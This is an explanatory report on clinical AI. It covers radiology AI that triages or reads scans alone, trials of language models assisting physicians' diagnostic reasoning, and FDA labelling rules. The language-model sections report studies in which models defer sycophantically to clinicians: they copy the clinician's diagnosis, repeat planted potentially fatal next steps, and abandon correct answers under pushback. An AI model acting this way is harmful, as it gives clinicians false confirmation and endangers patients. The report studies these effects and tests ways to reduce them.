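Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a Danish study by Louis Plesner and colleagues in which the AI flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal radiographs, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. For critical abnormalities, sensitivity was 99.8% for the AI and 93.5% for the reports. But the AI achieved this by flagging most of the normal radiographs too. That makes the comparison uneven, because a radiologist who called almost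 everything abnormal would also miss very little. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*, the AI could have taken over only 7.8% of all the radiographs.

The same team later tested another commercial AI at several thresholds. Physician's Weekly gives the AI's specificity at each sensitivity and reports that 62.8% of the radiographs had a notable finding. The table shows what those figures would mean for 1,000 radiographs.

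| AI's sensitivity | Reported by AI alone | Abnormal radiographs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 92 | 0.6 |
| 99.0% | 181 | 6 |
| 98.0% | 209 | 13 |

The last step, lowering the sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0%, is a poor trade-off because it saves 27 readings but adds about six missed abnormalities, or one for every four or five readings saved. The step from 99.9% to 99.0% saves about 16 readings for each added miss. Radiologists would also miss some of these abnormalities, so not every miss is additional.

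The severity of the misses also matters. When Plesner's team set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports (87.2%), the AI missed a critical finding in 2.2% of abnormal radiographs, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Plesner suggested in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* that radiologists avoid some serious mistakes because, unlike the AI, they interpret findings in light of the patient's situation. When the AI's sensitivity was set to 95.4% or higher, its rate of critical misses was no higher than that of the reports.

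*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at five British hospital sites, in which the AI analysed new radiographs without affecting anyone's care. Over 12 months, it classified 12,422 of 63,083 radiographs (20%) as normal. Expert reviewers found that it had missed something clinically significant in 31 of these.

Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 misses among all the radiographs. The more relevant rate for patients whose radiographs the AI would report alone is 31 in 12,422, or one in 400. The count of 31 also excludes findings that both the AI and the radiologist's report missed.

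### Should the AI decide or assist?

Agarwal and colleagues compared letting the AI decide a case, letting a radiologist decide alone, and letting a radiologist decide after seeing the AI's prediction. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the correct answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, while giving them the clinical history did.

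The average effect combined gains in some cases with losses in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction helped the radiologists, but the AI alone did even better, so involving a radiologist added cost without improving the result. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did worse with its prediction than without it. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw AI predictions.

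Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs to explain the losses:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only the information that the AI adds to their own. The radiologists had an estimated *b* of 0.26 and *d* of 0.87, so they gave the AI too little weight. With *d* close to 1, this mistake alone would make the AI's predictions less useful but not harmful, because the reader would still move in the right direction, but too little.

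The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. If 10% of all patients have the disease, 30% looks like a reason for more suspicion. But if the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a higher chance, the radiologist should become less suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 21.5% of assessments.

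In those assessments, the AI prediction moved the radiologists' stated probability an average of 0.043 further from the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 53.8% of assessments, where the radiologists would move in the right direction but possibly too far, it moved the probability 0.033 further away. In the remaining 24.7%, it moved the probability 0.111 closer. Weighted by how common they were, the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly.

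The researchers then calculated the cheapest way to assign cases, counting $10 for each radiologist reading and varying the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the cheapest assignment has the AI decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, it involves radiologists in about half the cases, mostly without showing them the AI prediction. The most accurate division made fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything, and saved about $5 per patient.

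This recommendation depends on the mistakes that radiologists currently make. If they combined the AI's predictions with their own information correctly, the best policy would show them the predictions in many more cases, so better training might change the recommendation. The calculation also covered one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for one disease may notice another.

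*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports a later experiment on fact-checking, recommends a slightly different policy, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people see its prediction in the uncertain ones. However, showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Both experiments therefore favour dividing cases, but neither gives a strong reason to show people AI output on the cases they receive.

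### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious form of division, using the AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Screen reading fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader. Unlike readers in a pure deferral system, the radiologists saw the AI output, including marks on suspicious findings, according to Lund University.

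Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main outcome.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly met their standard. The trial does not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.031), and the rise occurred for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the ducts.

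This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the radiologists used the system on real patients and the researchers followed the women afterwards. But the trial tested all parts of the workflow together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks, or whether low scores falsely reassured some readers. The results also don't support removing the remaining reader, who may have found cancers in examinations with low scores.

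### Does division remove anchoring?

Dividing cases between AI and human readers prevents the readers from anchoring on the AI's result only if they see no AI output and cannot infer it from being assigned the case. MASAI did not meet this condition. The software showed radiologists its scores and marks, and even if it had hidden them, a radiologist who knew that an examination needed only one reader could have inferred that its score was low.

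Removing only the normal cases also raises the share of abnormal cases among the rest, so readers who know this have reason to be more suspicious before opening an image. In Storey and colleagues' trial, radiologists reported about 47% of all the radiographs as abnormal, and 57% of those that the AI did not call normal. The relative change is larger in screening. If 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the AI removes the examinations of 63% of the healthy women and 3% of those with cancer, the remaining examinations contain almost 16 cancers per 1,000, more than two and a half times the original rate.

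Disease is more common in the remaining list, so some extra suspicion is reasonable. But the higher prevalence can also change readers' standards, as it probably did for the Swedish radiologists whose test set was half cancers. A simulation that reuses decisions from an ordinary list cannot capture this shift, so it may underestimate both the false alarms readers would raise and the cancers they would find.

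If the AI also removes confident positives, as in Leibig and colleagues' simulation, disease may be about as common in the remaining list as in the original one. A reader who receives a case then learns little about whether disease is present, but does learn that the AI was not confident about it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such systems may change what readers expect of the cases they receive. The unassisted radiologists in their study did not face this problem, because the AI had not selected their cases.

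The wildlife experiment tested how much these clues matter. People judged 80 images that the AI had deferred to humans. They saw a quarter of the images with only a message that the AI had deferred, a quarter with only its prediction, a quarter with both, and a quarter with neither. They were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right on only half of them, so its predictions added nothing useful.

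Knowing about the deferral seems to have helped these participants, perhaps because it made them look more carefully. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues missed more needed treatments after a similar message, but they still saw some of the AI's predictions for the same patient. No comparable experiment has tested radiologists who receive whole cases from a deferral system.

Readers can infer that the AI found a case difficult because it is on their list. A department could make this inference less reliable by adding an unlabelled random sample of the AI's confident cases. The extra readings would reduce the time saved, but they would also provide a human opinion on cases that nobody would otherwise read.

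### Confident errors

Leibig and colleagues' results show what can happen as the AI takes over more of the normal examinations. All three deferral settings in the table use the same upper threshold.

| | Normal examinations removed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Cautious lower threshold | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Middle | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
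| High | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose the cautious threshold so that 1% of cancers would score below it, and the high one so that 5% would. Sensitivity was 2.7 percentage points lower with the high threshold than with the cautious one. If the thresholds worked as intended, individual radiologists had found about two-thirds of the extra cancers that the AI would have dismissed at the high threshold. That proportion would be lower if the study had included cancers that both original readers missed.

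In this simulation the AI replaced only one of the two readers, so the other could still catch its confident errors. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would save more work. But both would then depend on the same AI, so double reading would offer no protection when it confidently called a cancer normal. Leibig and colleagues say that researchers should first study the effects on interval cancers.

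### New scanners and different patients

The thresholds may also perform differently at another hospital. Leibig and colleagues' results were stable at the two new sites and on machines from the three manufacturers they tested. They used the 12.3% of their images that came from other manufacturers for training but not for testing. The AI working alone was less stable. They had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but at the new sites its sensitivity fell 2.6 percentage points short.

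A failure of this kind could at first look like a success. Suppose the AI gave slightly lower scores to images from a new scanner, so that the middle threshold behaved like the high one. The AI would remove 74% of normal examinations instead of 63%, and the department would notice a lighter workload. Sensitivity would fall from 89.8% to 88.3%, but the department would learn of the additional missed cancers only months or years later.

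The proportion of the AI's normal reports that are wrong depends on the mix of patients, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Plesner's first study, 72% of the radiographs were abnormal. The AI would have called about 120 normal radiographs and 10 abnormal ones normal, so about one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. In a clinic where only 10% of radiographs were abnormal, about one in 280 would be wrong. A hospital that adopts another hospital's threshold therefore can't assume it will have the same error rate. Before any patient depended on the AI, the hospital could run a silent trial on its own scanners and patients, like the one by Storey and colleagues, to find out how many cases the AI would keep and which abnormalities it would miss.

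## Forming a diagnosis before consulting a language model

A clinician can consult a large language model by typing in a description of a patient, and the model's answer can change if the clinician mentions a suspected diagnosis. An imaging system, by contrast, gives a scan the same score whatever the radiologist thinks of it.

Anchoring can affect both the clinician, who may give too much weight to the model's diagnosis, and the model, whose answer may drift towards the clinician's. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer may protect the clinician's judgement, but if the clinician then pastes that diagnosis into the model, the answer is no longer an independent second opinion. The evidence favours having the clinician and the model each list possible diagnoses before either sees the other's, although no trial has yet tested that complete procedure.

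### Lists, reasons and arguments

A language model usually outputs a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with reasons for and against each and suggestions for the next tests. Such a list is harder to call right or wrong than a mark on a mammogram, because the correct diagnosis may be ranked fourth, or the list may be sound but the suggested test useless.

Researchers often grade physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their final diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The three diagnoses and their evidence were worth 15 points, the final diagnosis two and the next steps two. A score of 75% in such a trial means that physicians earned 75% of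 the available points, not that they correctly diagnosed 75% of the patients.

The clinician can also question the model's answer. In a later trial, a model described a patient as having a fever, and a physician objected that the case description did not say so. The model immediately agreed, noting that the measured temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). This is useful when the clinician is right, but a model that agrees so readily may also agree when the clinician is wrong.

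Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, because it can convey more confidence than the answer warrants. None of the studies in Sánchez's review tested this directly.

### A chatbot with no set workflow

In a trial in late 2023, Goh and colleagues let 25 physicians use GPT-4, through ChatGPT, alongside their usual reference sources, while another 25 had only the usual sources. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and those with ChatGPT could use it as they liked.

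The physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later trials have found larger benefits. In a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, those who used the newer GPT-4o averaged 71%, versus 43% for those with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the researchers work.

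### The trial of AI first and AI second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused Goh and colleagues' six cases and scoring scheme to test whether a set workflow would help. They gave a GPT-4 system detailed instructions to analyse a case, compare its answer with the physician's, list agreements and disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

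The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and saw its diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and kept or revised those answers. The AI-second group immediately saw a comparison of their answers with the system's, while the AI-first group could choose to see one.

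| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% or 90% |

The paper reports 90% for the AI alone in its abstract but 87% in its results text. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% may be a rounded median and the 87% a mean. Neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI alone.

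Both workflows did significantly better than conventional resources. The figure for conventional resources comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before consulting the AI, so that group's improvement includes any benefit from looking at a case again. The AI-first group gave no answers without AI, so its gain is measured against the AI-second group's answers.

Everett and colleagues credit the customised system for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because the AI alone scored about the same in both. But the participants also differed, and they report that first-time users of generative AI made up 32% of the earlier trial and 8% of theirs.

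### How much did the order matter?

The overall difference of 3 percentage points between AI first and AI second was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The interval makes a large advantage for AI second unlikely but is compatible with a moderate advantage for AI first.

The two groups differed more clearly on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point out of four. The groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

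The 8.9-point difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.026 suggests, because the researchers used a simple t-test, which treats cases as independent even though each physician completed several. Some of the difference may also reflect a workflow that didn't run as planned. Six physicians in the AI-second group sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, and the system left out the promised comparison in 10% of AI-second cases.

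If the difference is real, physicians may have held on to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did, though the physicians were much more willing to revise. Even the 14 in the AI-second group who had no further conversation with the system all changed something in their answers. Another possible reason for the difference is that the AI-second group received a less independent opinion, because the model had already seen their answers.

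In the AI-second group, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). In 11 of those 12, it fell by one point out of four. In total, 102 points were gained and 13 lost.

Those 12 cases are the closest the trial comes to measuring harm. The researchers planted no errors, and the system scored about 90% alone, so physicians had few chances to follow bad advice. The AI-first group gave no answers before seeing the AI's output, so there is no way to count how often the AI made their answers worse. The trial therefore does not show which order protects better when the model is wrong.

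Answering before consulting the AI added little time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds with AI second and 631 seconds with AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who had departed from the procedure raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant.

### When the model anchors on the clinician

Everett and colleagues instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it often did not. The researchers checked a random sample of 29 cases from each group, covering two of the six patients.

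Researchers compared the model's list with the three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had given for the same patient. The list contained all three in 48% of cases (about 14 of 29) when the model had seen that physician's answers, and in 3% (about 1 of 29) when it had seen only the case, as in the AI-first group. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% and 24%, respectively.

The model was instructed to work independently, but its input still included the physician's list. Everett and colleagues also point to the models' training, which rewards answers that human evaluators prefer. Evaluators may prefer agreement, so training can favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

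This matters because a clinician naturally treats agreement as confirmation. Suppose a clinician's leading diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. An independent model puts the same diagnosis first in 80% of cases when it is right and in 10% when it is wrong. If the model agrees, the chance that the diagnosis is right becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 92%

Now suppose the model has seen the clinician's diagnosis, and repeats it in 95% of cases when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the chance to only

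(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 70%

These figures are invented, but they show that a clinician who mistakes the second answer for an independent opinion will be far too confident. The mistake is easy to make because both answers look the same on screen.

### Good and bad input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect on a larger scale. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight language models, which differed in the model or in how much reasoning it did before answering. Each variant answered each case 20 times under three conditions:

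- The model received only the facts of the case.
- It also received an expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis, and appropriate next steps.
- It received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

The instructions always told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. On average, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often after expert input and 5.4 points less often after misleading input. The gain was significant for all 21 variants, and the loss was significant for 14. GPT-4o lost the most, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

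The gain from sharing a list that contains the correct diagnosis is less useful than its size suggests, even though it appears almost four times as large as the loss from sharing a list that omits it. A model could improve simply by copying the expert's list, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. A clinician also needs the model to add the correct diagnosis only when the list lacks it, which is when sharing the list does harm.

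GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it worked alone, and in 65.1% after misleading input. So for every 100 cases in which a clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, showing the model the clinician's incomplete list would lead it to omit about ten correct diagnoses that it could otherwise have supplied. For GPT-4o, the number would be about 30.

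A drawback of withholding the clinician's list from the model is that the model will more often omit a diagnosis the clinician had right, which could lead the clinician to drop it. Lopez and colleagues did not test this, because no clinicians read the answers in their experiment.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated 246 of the planted next steps as potentially harmful, with harms ranging from mild to fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 answers, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. A clinician who proposes such a step and then finds it in the model's supposedly independent plan receives false reassurance about their own mistake.

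Lopez and colleagues also analysed 67 sets of answers that physicians gave in Everett and colleagues' trial. GPT-4o listed at least three of the same diagnoses as the physician in 8.3% of answers when the model worked alone and in 79.4% when it had seen the physician's list. This confirms that the effect does not depend on the polished expert lists from published cases.

### Can the clinician learn anything by arguing?

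A clinician who disagrees with a model may be tempted to argue with it and see whether it changes its answer. Lopez and colleagues tested this. The clinician's message argued for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly. All the arguments in the table included supporting reasons.

| Model | Changes its answer when the clinician is right | Changes its answer when the clinician is wrong | Chance that the clinician is right, if the model changes |
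|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 12% | 7% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that either the clinician or the model is right and that each was equally likely to be right before the argument. If the model changes its answer in a share *r* of cases where the clinician is right and a share *w* of cases where the clinician is wrong, the chance that the clinician is right when the model changes its answer is *r* / (*r* + *w*).

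Persuading GPT-4o to change its answer is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. A change of answer by GPT-5 with extended reasoning is better evidence, but it changed its answer so seldom that an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the clinician is wrong. If GPT-5 kept its diagnosis, the clinician's chance of being right would fall only from 50% to 44%.

Whether the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis also mattered, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician offered reasons for a wrong one, and in 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up the correct diagnosis in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. A hospital can't assume that a habit that works with one model will be safe with another, or with the next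 version of the same model.

### Making the model harder to sway

Lopez and colleagues tested three ways to limit the damage without retraining a model.

Many models can use more computation to reason about a problem before they answer. This reduced the loss that misleading input caused in GPT-5 from 10.4 percentage points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern.

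**Warnings in the prompt.** The researchers tested three prompts on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, one stated that the clinician was not confident, and one did both. Misleading input had made the model's list less likely to contain the correct diagnosis. For GPT-5 and Gemini, all three prompts restored the rate to that of the model working alone. For Claude, the warning about inexperience restored it, and the other two prompts raised it slightly above that level. None of the prompts removed the benefit of expert input.

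The warnings were less effective at moving the correct diagnosis to the top of the list. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all on this measure. The warnings also did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal suggestions, and one warning made it repeat them more often.

Lopez and colleagues recommend interfaces that ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and pass this on to the model. A clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis would have no uncertainty to flag. The experiment avoided this problem by adding a statement of uncertainty to every case, whether the list of diagnoses was good or bad. An interface could do the same.

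Another safeguard is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in the 20 answers, but only 5.3% passed this filter. The filter also kept 73.1% of the helpful steps. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a clinician normally sees only one answer, which would contain fewer harmful steps than 20 answers. Running the model many times also costs more, and the filter can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently.

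### Trials that planted errors

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial in Pakistan to find out how wrong AI advice affects physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of them received the original recommendations. The other half received the same recommendations with errors inserted into three of the six, so that the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

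| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted differences of 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points were both highly significant. The right-hand column averages the cases with good and bad advice, so it understates the effect of an error. If the errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians' average score and their rate of correct leading diagnoses were both about 62% in those cases.

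The physicians had more training than most in how AI fails and were free to ignore the recommendations, but evidently neither protected them from flawed advice. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a way to limit the harm. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different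 developers.

Physicians who saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the benefit could have come from either. The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. Models can share the same weaknesses, so other models are probably worse at spotting an error that ChatGPT makes by itself than one that a researcher has inserted into a good answer. If all three models missed the error, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing.

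Neither trial varied whether physicians formed a diagnosis before consulting the recommendations. Physicians consulted them at their own discretion, so some may have formed a diagnosis first and others may not have. The trials show that wrong advice does harm and that a visible warning can reduce that harm, but they don't show whether committing to a diagnosis first would also help.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit, and extra reasoning by the model did not restore it.

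### Does a list protect against a wrong first choice?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that a ranked list of diagnoses was less safe than a single diagnosis, even though a list reminds the clinician of alternatives. In their experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI, and each of the other three saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any mistakes in the answers were GPT-4's own.

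Radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with no AI. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if GPT-4's explanation was otherwise correct, and in 80% if the explanation was wrong too. When the single diagnosis was wrong, they gave it in 25% and 31% of cases, respectively.

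The difference is large but based on few cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the ranked-list format, and its diagnosis was wrong in five in the single-diagnosis format. These were not all the same cases, so unaided radiologists might also make some of the mistakes GPT-4 made in the list format.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their figures give this limited support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). Step-by-step reasoning was still better overall after the researchers adjusted for whether the answers were correct, but it may help radiologists accept good advice more than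 it helps them reject bad advice.

### Keeping the two lists apart

Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use an easily swayed model to obtain its list before they enter their own reasoning. This "model-first" rule concerns what the model sees, and does not require the clinician to see the model's answer first. A procedure can protect both:

1. The clinician writes a short ranked list of diagnoses, with the main evidence for and against each, a level of confidence and the intended next step. The software saves it where the model has no access to it.
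2. The clinician or the software opens a new session and gives the model the facts of the case: symptoms, history, examination and test results. It leaves out working diagnoses, assessments in earlier notes and referral questions such as "pneumonia?"
3. The model produces its own ranked list and next steps, and the software saves these too.
4. The interface shows the two lists side by side and highlights any diagnosis or next step that appears on only one.
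5. For each important difference, the clinician looks for a finding or test that would distinguish between the diagnoses, and checks the facts in the model's answer against the patient's record.
6. The clinician keeps or revises the original list and records the reason for any change.

The clinician can still discuss the case with the model afterwards. Both original lists are on file by then, so nobody can mistake a sudden agreement for independent confirmation. The saved lists offer the same protection if the hospital asks the model to combine them. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can occur when the lists are combined, even if the workflow carefully kept them separate until then. Ordinary software that only matches diagnoses would avoid this, but it could not comment on the evidence.

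Research supports some steps better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The clinician answers first | Everett and colleagues tested this. Scores rose after the AI's answer, but were no higher than with AI first. |
| The model works from the facts alone | Lopez and colleagues tested this on models. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-first group received such answers. |
| Neither sees the other's list until both are complete | Inferred |
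| The interface compares the lists | Everett and colleagues tested a comparison written by the model, but only as part of the whole system. |
| The clinician checks the facts and records reasons | Inferred |

Collecting the clinician's list of diagnoses first is at least practical. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked their diagnoses in a web application before and after they had access to a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, though there was no comparison group. A teacher or a hospital could collect the same before-and-after rankings to see which changes were improvements.

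The second step is the hardest to do well. The trials gave physicians and models the same complete case descriptions. In practice, a clinician who suspects a blood clot asks about leg pain and recent flights, and may never ask questions that would suggest other diagnoses. The resulting description can lead the model towards diagnosing a clot even if it doesn't contain the word "clot". Drawing the facts directly from the patient's record and including findings that don't fit the suspected diagnosis should reduce this problem, but neither can provide answers to questions that nobody asked the patient.

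Some tools give physicians no chance to form a separate judgement first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still talking to the patient and forming hypotheses. Early suggestions could prompt a useful question that the physician would think of too late if they only compared lists afterwards, but they could also narrow the conversation around a wrong diagnosis. As a compromise, the system could suggest only questions during the consultation and withhold its diagnoses until the physician has recorded a list.

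A trial of the full procedure could use four groups, varying whether the physician answers before seeing the model's list and whether the model sees the physician's list. Some of the model's answers would need to contain errors, preferably real ones from earlier use, and the researchers would report results separately for correct and wrong advice. Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases to detect a 10-point difference between two groups, so this trial would need several times as many.

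## Intended-use labels, records and liability

A hospital can't choose freely among these designs, because a device's label defines who may use it and when during the reading. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for that use before the manufacturer can sell the device.

For software that assists readers, FDA's rules require evidence that readers perform better with the device, but not that they handle its mistakes well. The rules also do little to make readers follow the reading order on the device's label. Hospitals have a legal reason to enforce that order themselves, because mock jurors in experiments were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read a scan before seeing the AI result.

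### How a label fixes the reading order

Radiology AI usually reaches the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The device must also meet "special controls", the requirements for its type. For software that detects or diagnoses disease on images, federal regulations (eCFR) require a label that describes the "intended reading protocol" and evidence that readers improve when they follow the instructions. The manufacturer therefore fixes the reading order when it designs the study and writes the label.

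The table shows the four main kinds of use.

| Use | What the user does | Evidence FDA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Second-read | Reads unaided, then opens the marks and looks again | Readers perform better with the device |
| Concurrent | Reads with the marks visible, but still examines the whole image | Readers perform better with the device |
| Triage-only | Gives flagged scans priority, and reads every scan in the ordinary way | The device makes triage more effective, for example by shortening the wait for urgent scans |
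| Autonomous | Takes good images and arranges follow-up care | The AI is accurate under the expected conditions |

The regulations classify assistive software by its task, not by reading protocols such as second-read or concurrent use. Detection software (21 CFR 892.2070) marks places that may be abnormal, diagnostic software (892.2060) assesses lesions that may be cancer, and a combined class (892.2090) does both. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA describes diagnostic software as scoring a suspicious finding that the user has defined. This is close to interactive CAD.

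A short phrase in an intended-use statement can set when the clinician may look at the AI output. Overjet Periapical Radiolucency Assist, which FDA cleared in September 2023, marks dark areas around the roots of teeth on dental X-rays. Its intended-use statement, reproduced by Innolitics, includes the phrase "concurrent read computer-assisted detection software", so the dentist may look at the marks from the start.

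The Overjet statement also specifies that the device does not replace a complete review by the dentist. The extra cancers missed in the Nottingham study suggest that such an instruction is hard to follow.

### What the reader studies have to show

According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, regulators often expect a fully crossed reader study, in which every reader interprets every case both with and without the device. The rules for the combined class are the strictest, and their current text dates from June 2025. Readers in studies for this class must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a study of specialists alone would not support a label for residents. This requirement is useful because residents in the aneurysm study responded much more strongly to the marks than specialists did. FDA (2021) cleared MammoScreen 2.0, a mammography program, in the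 combined class.

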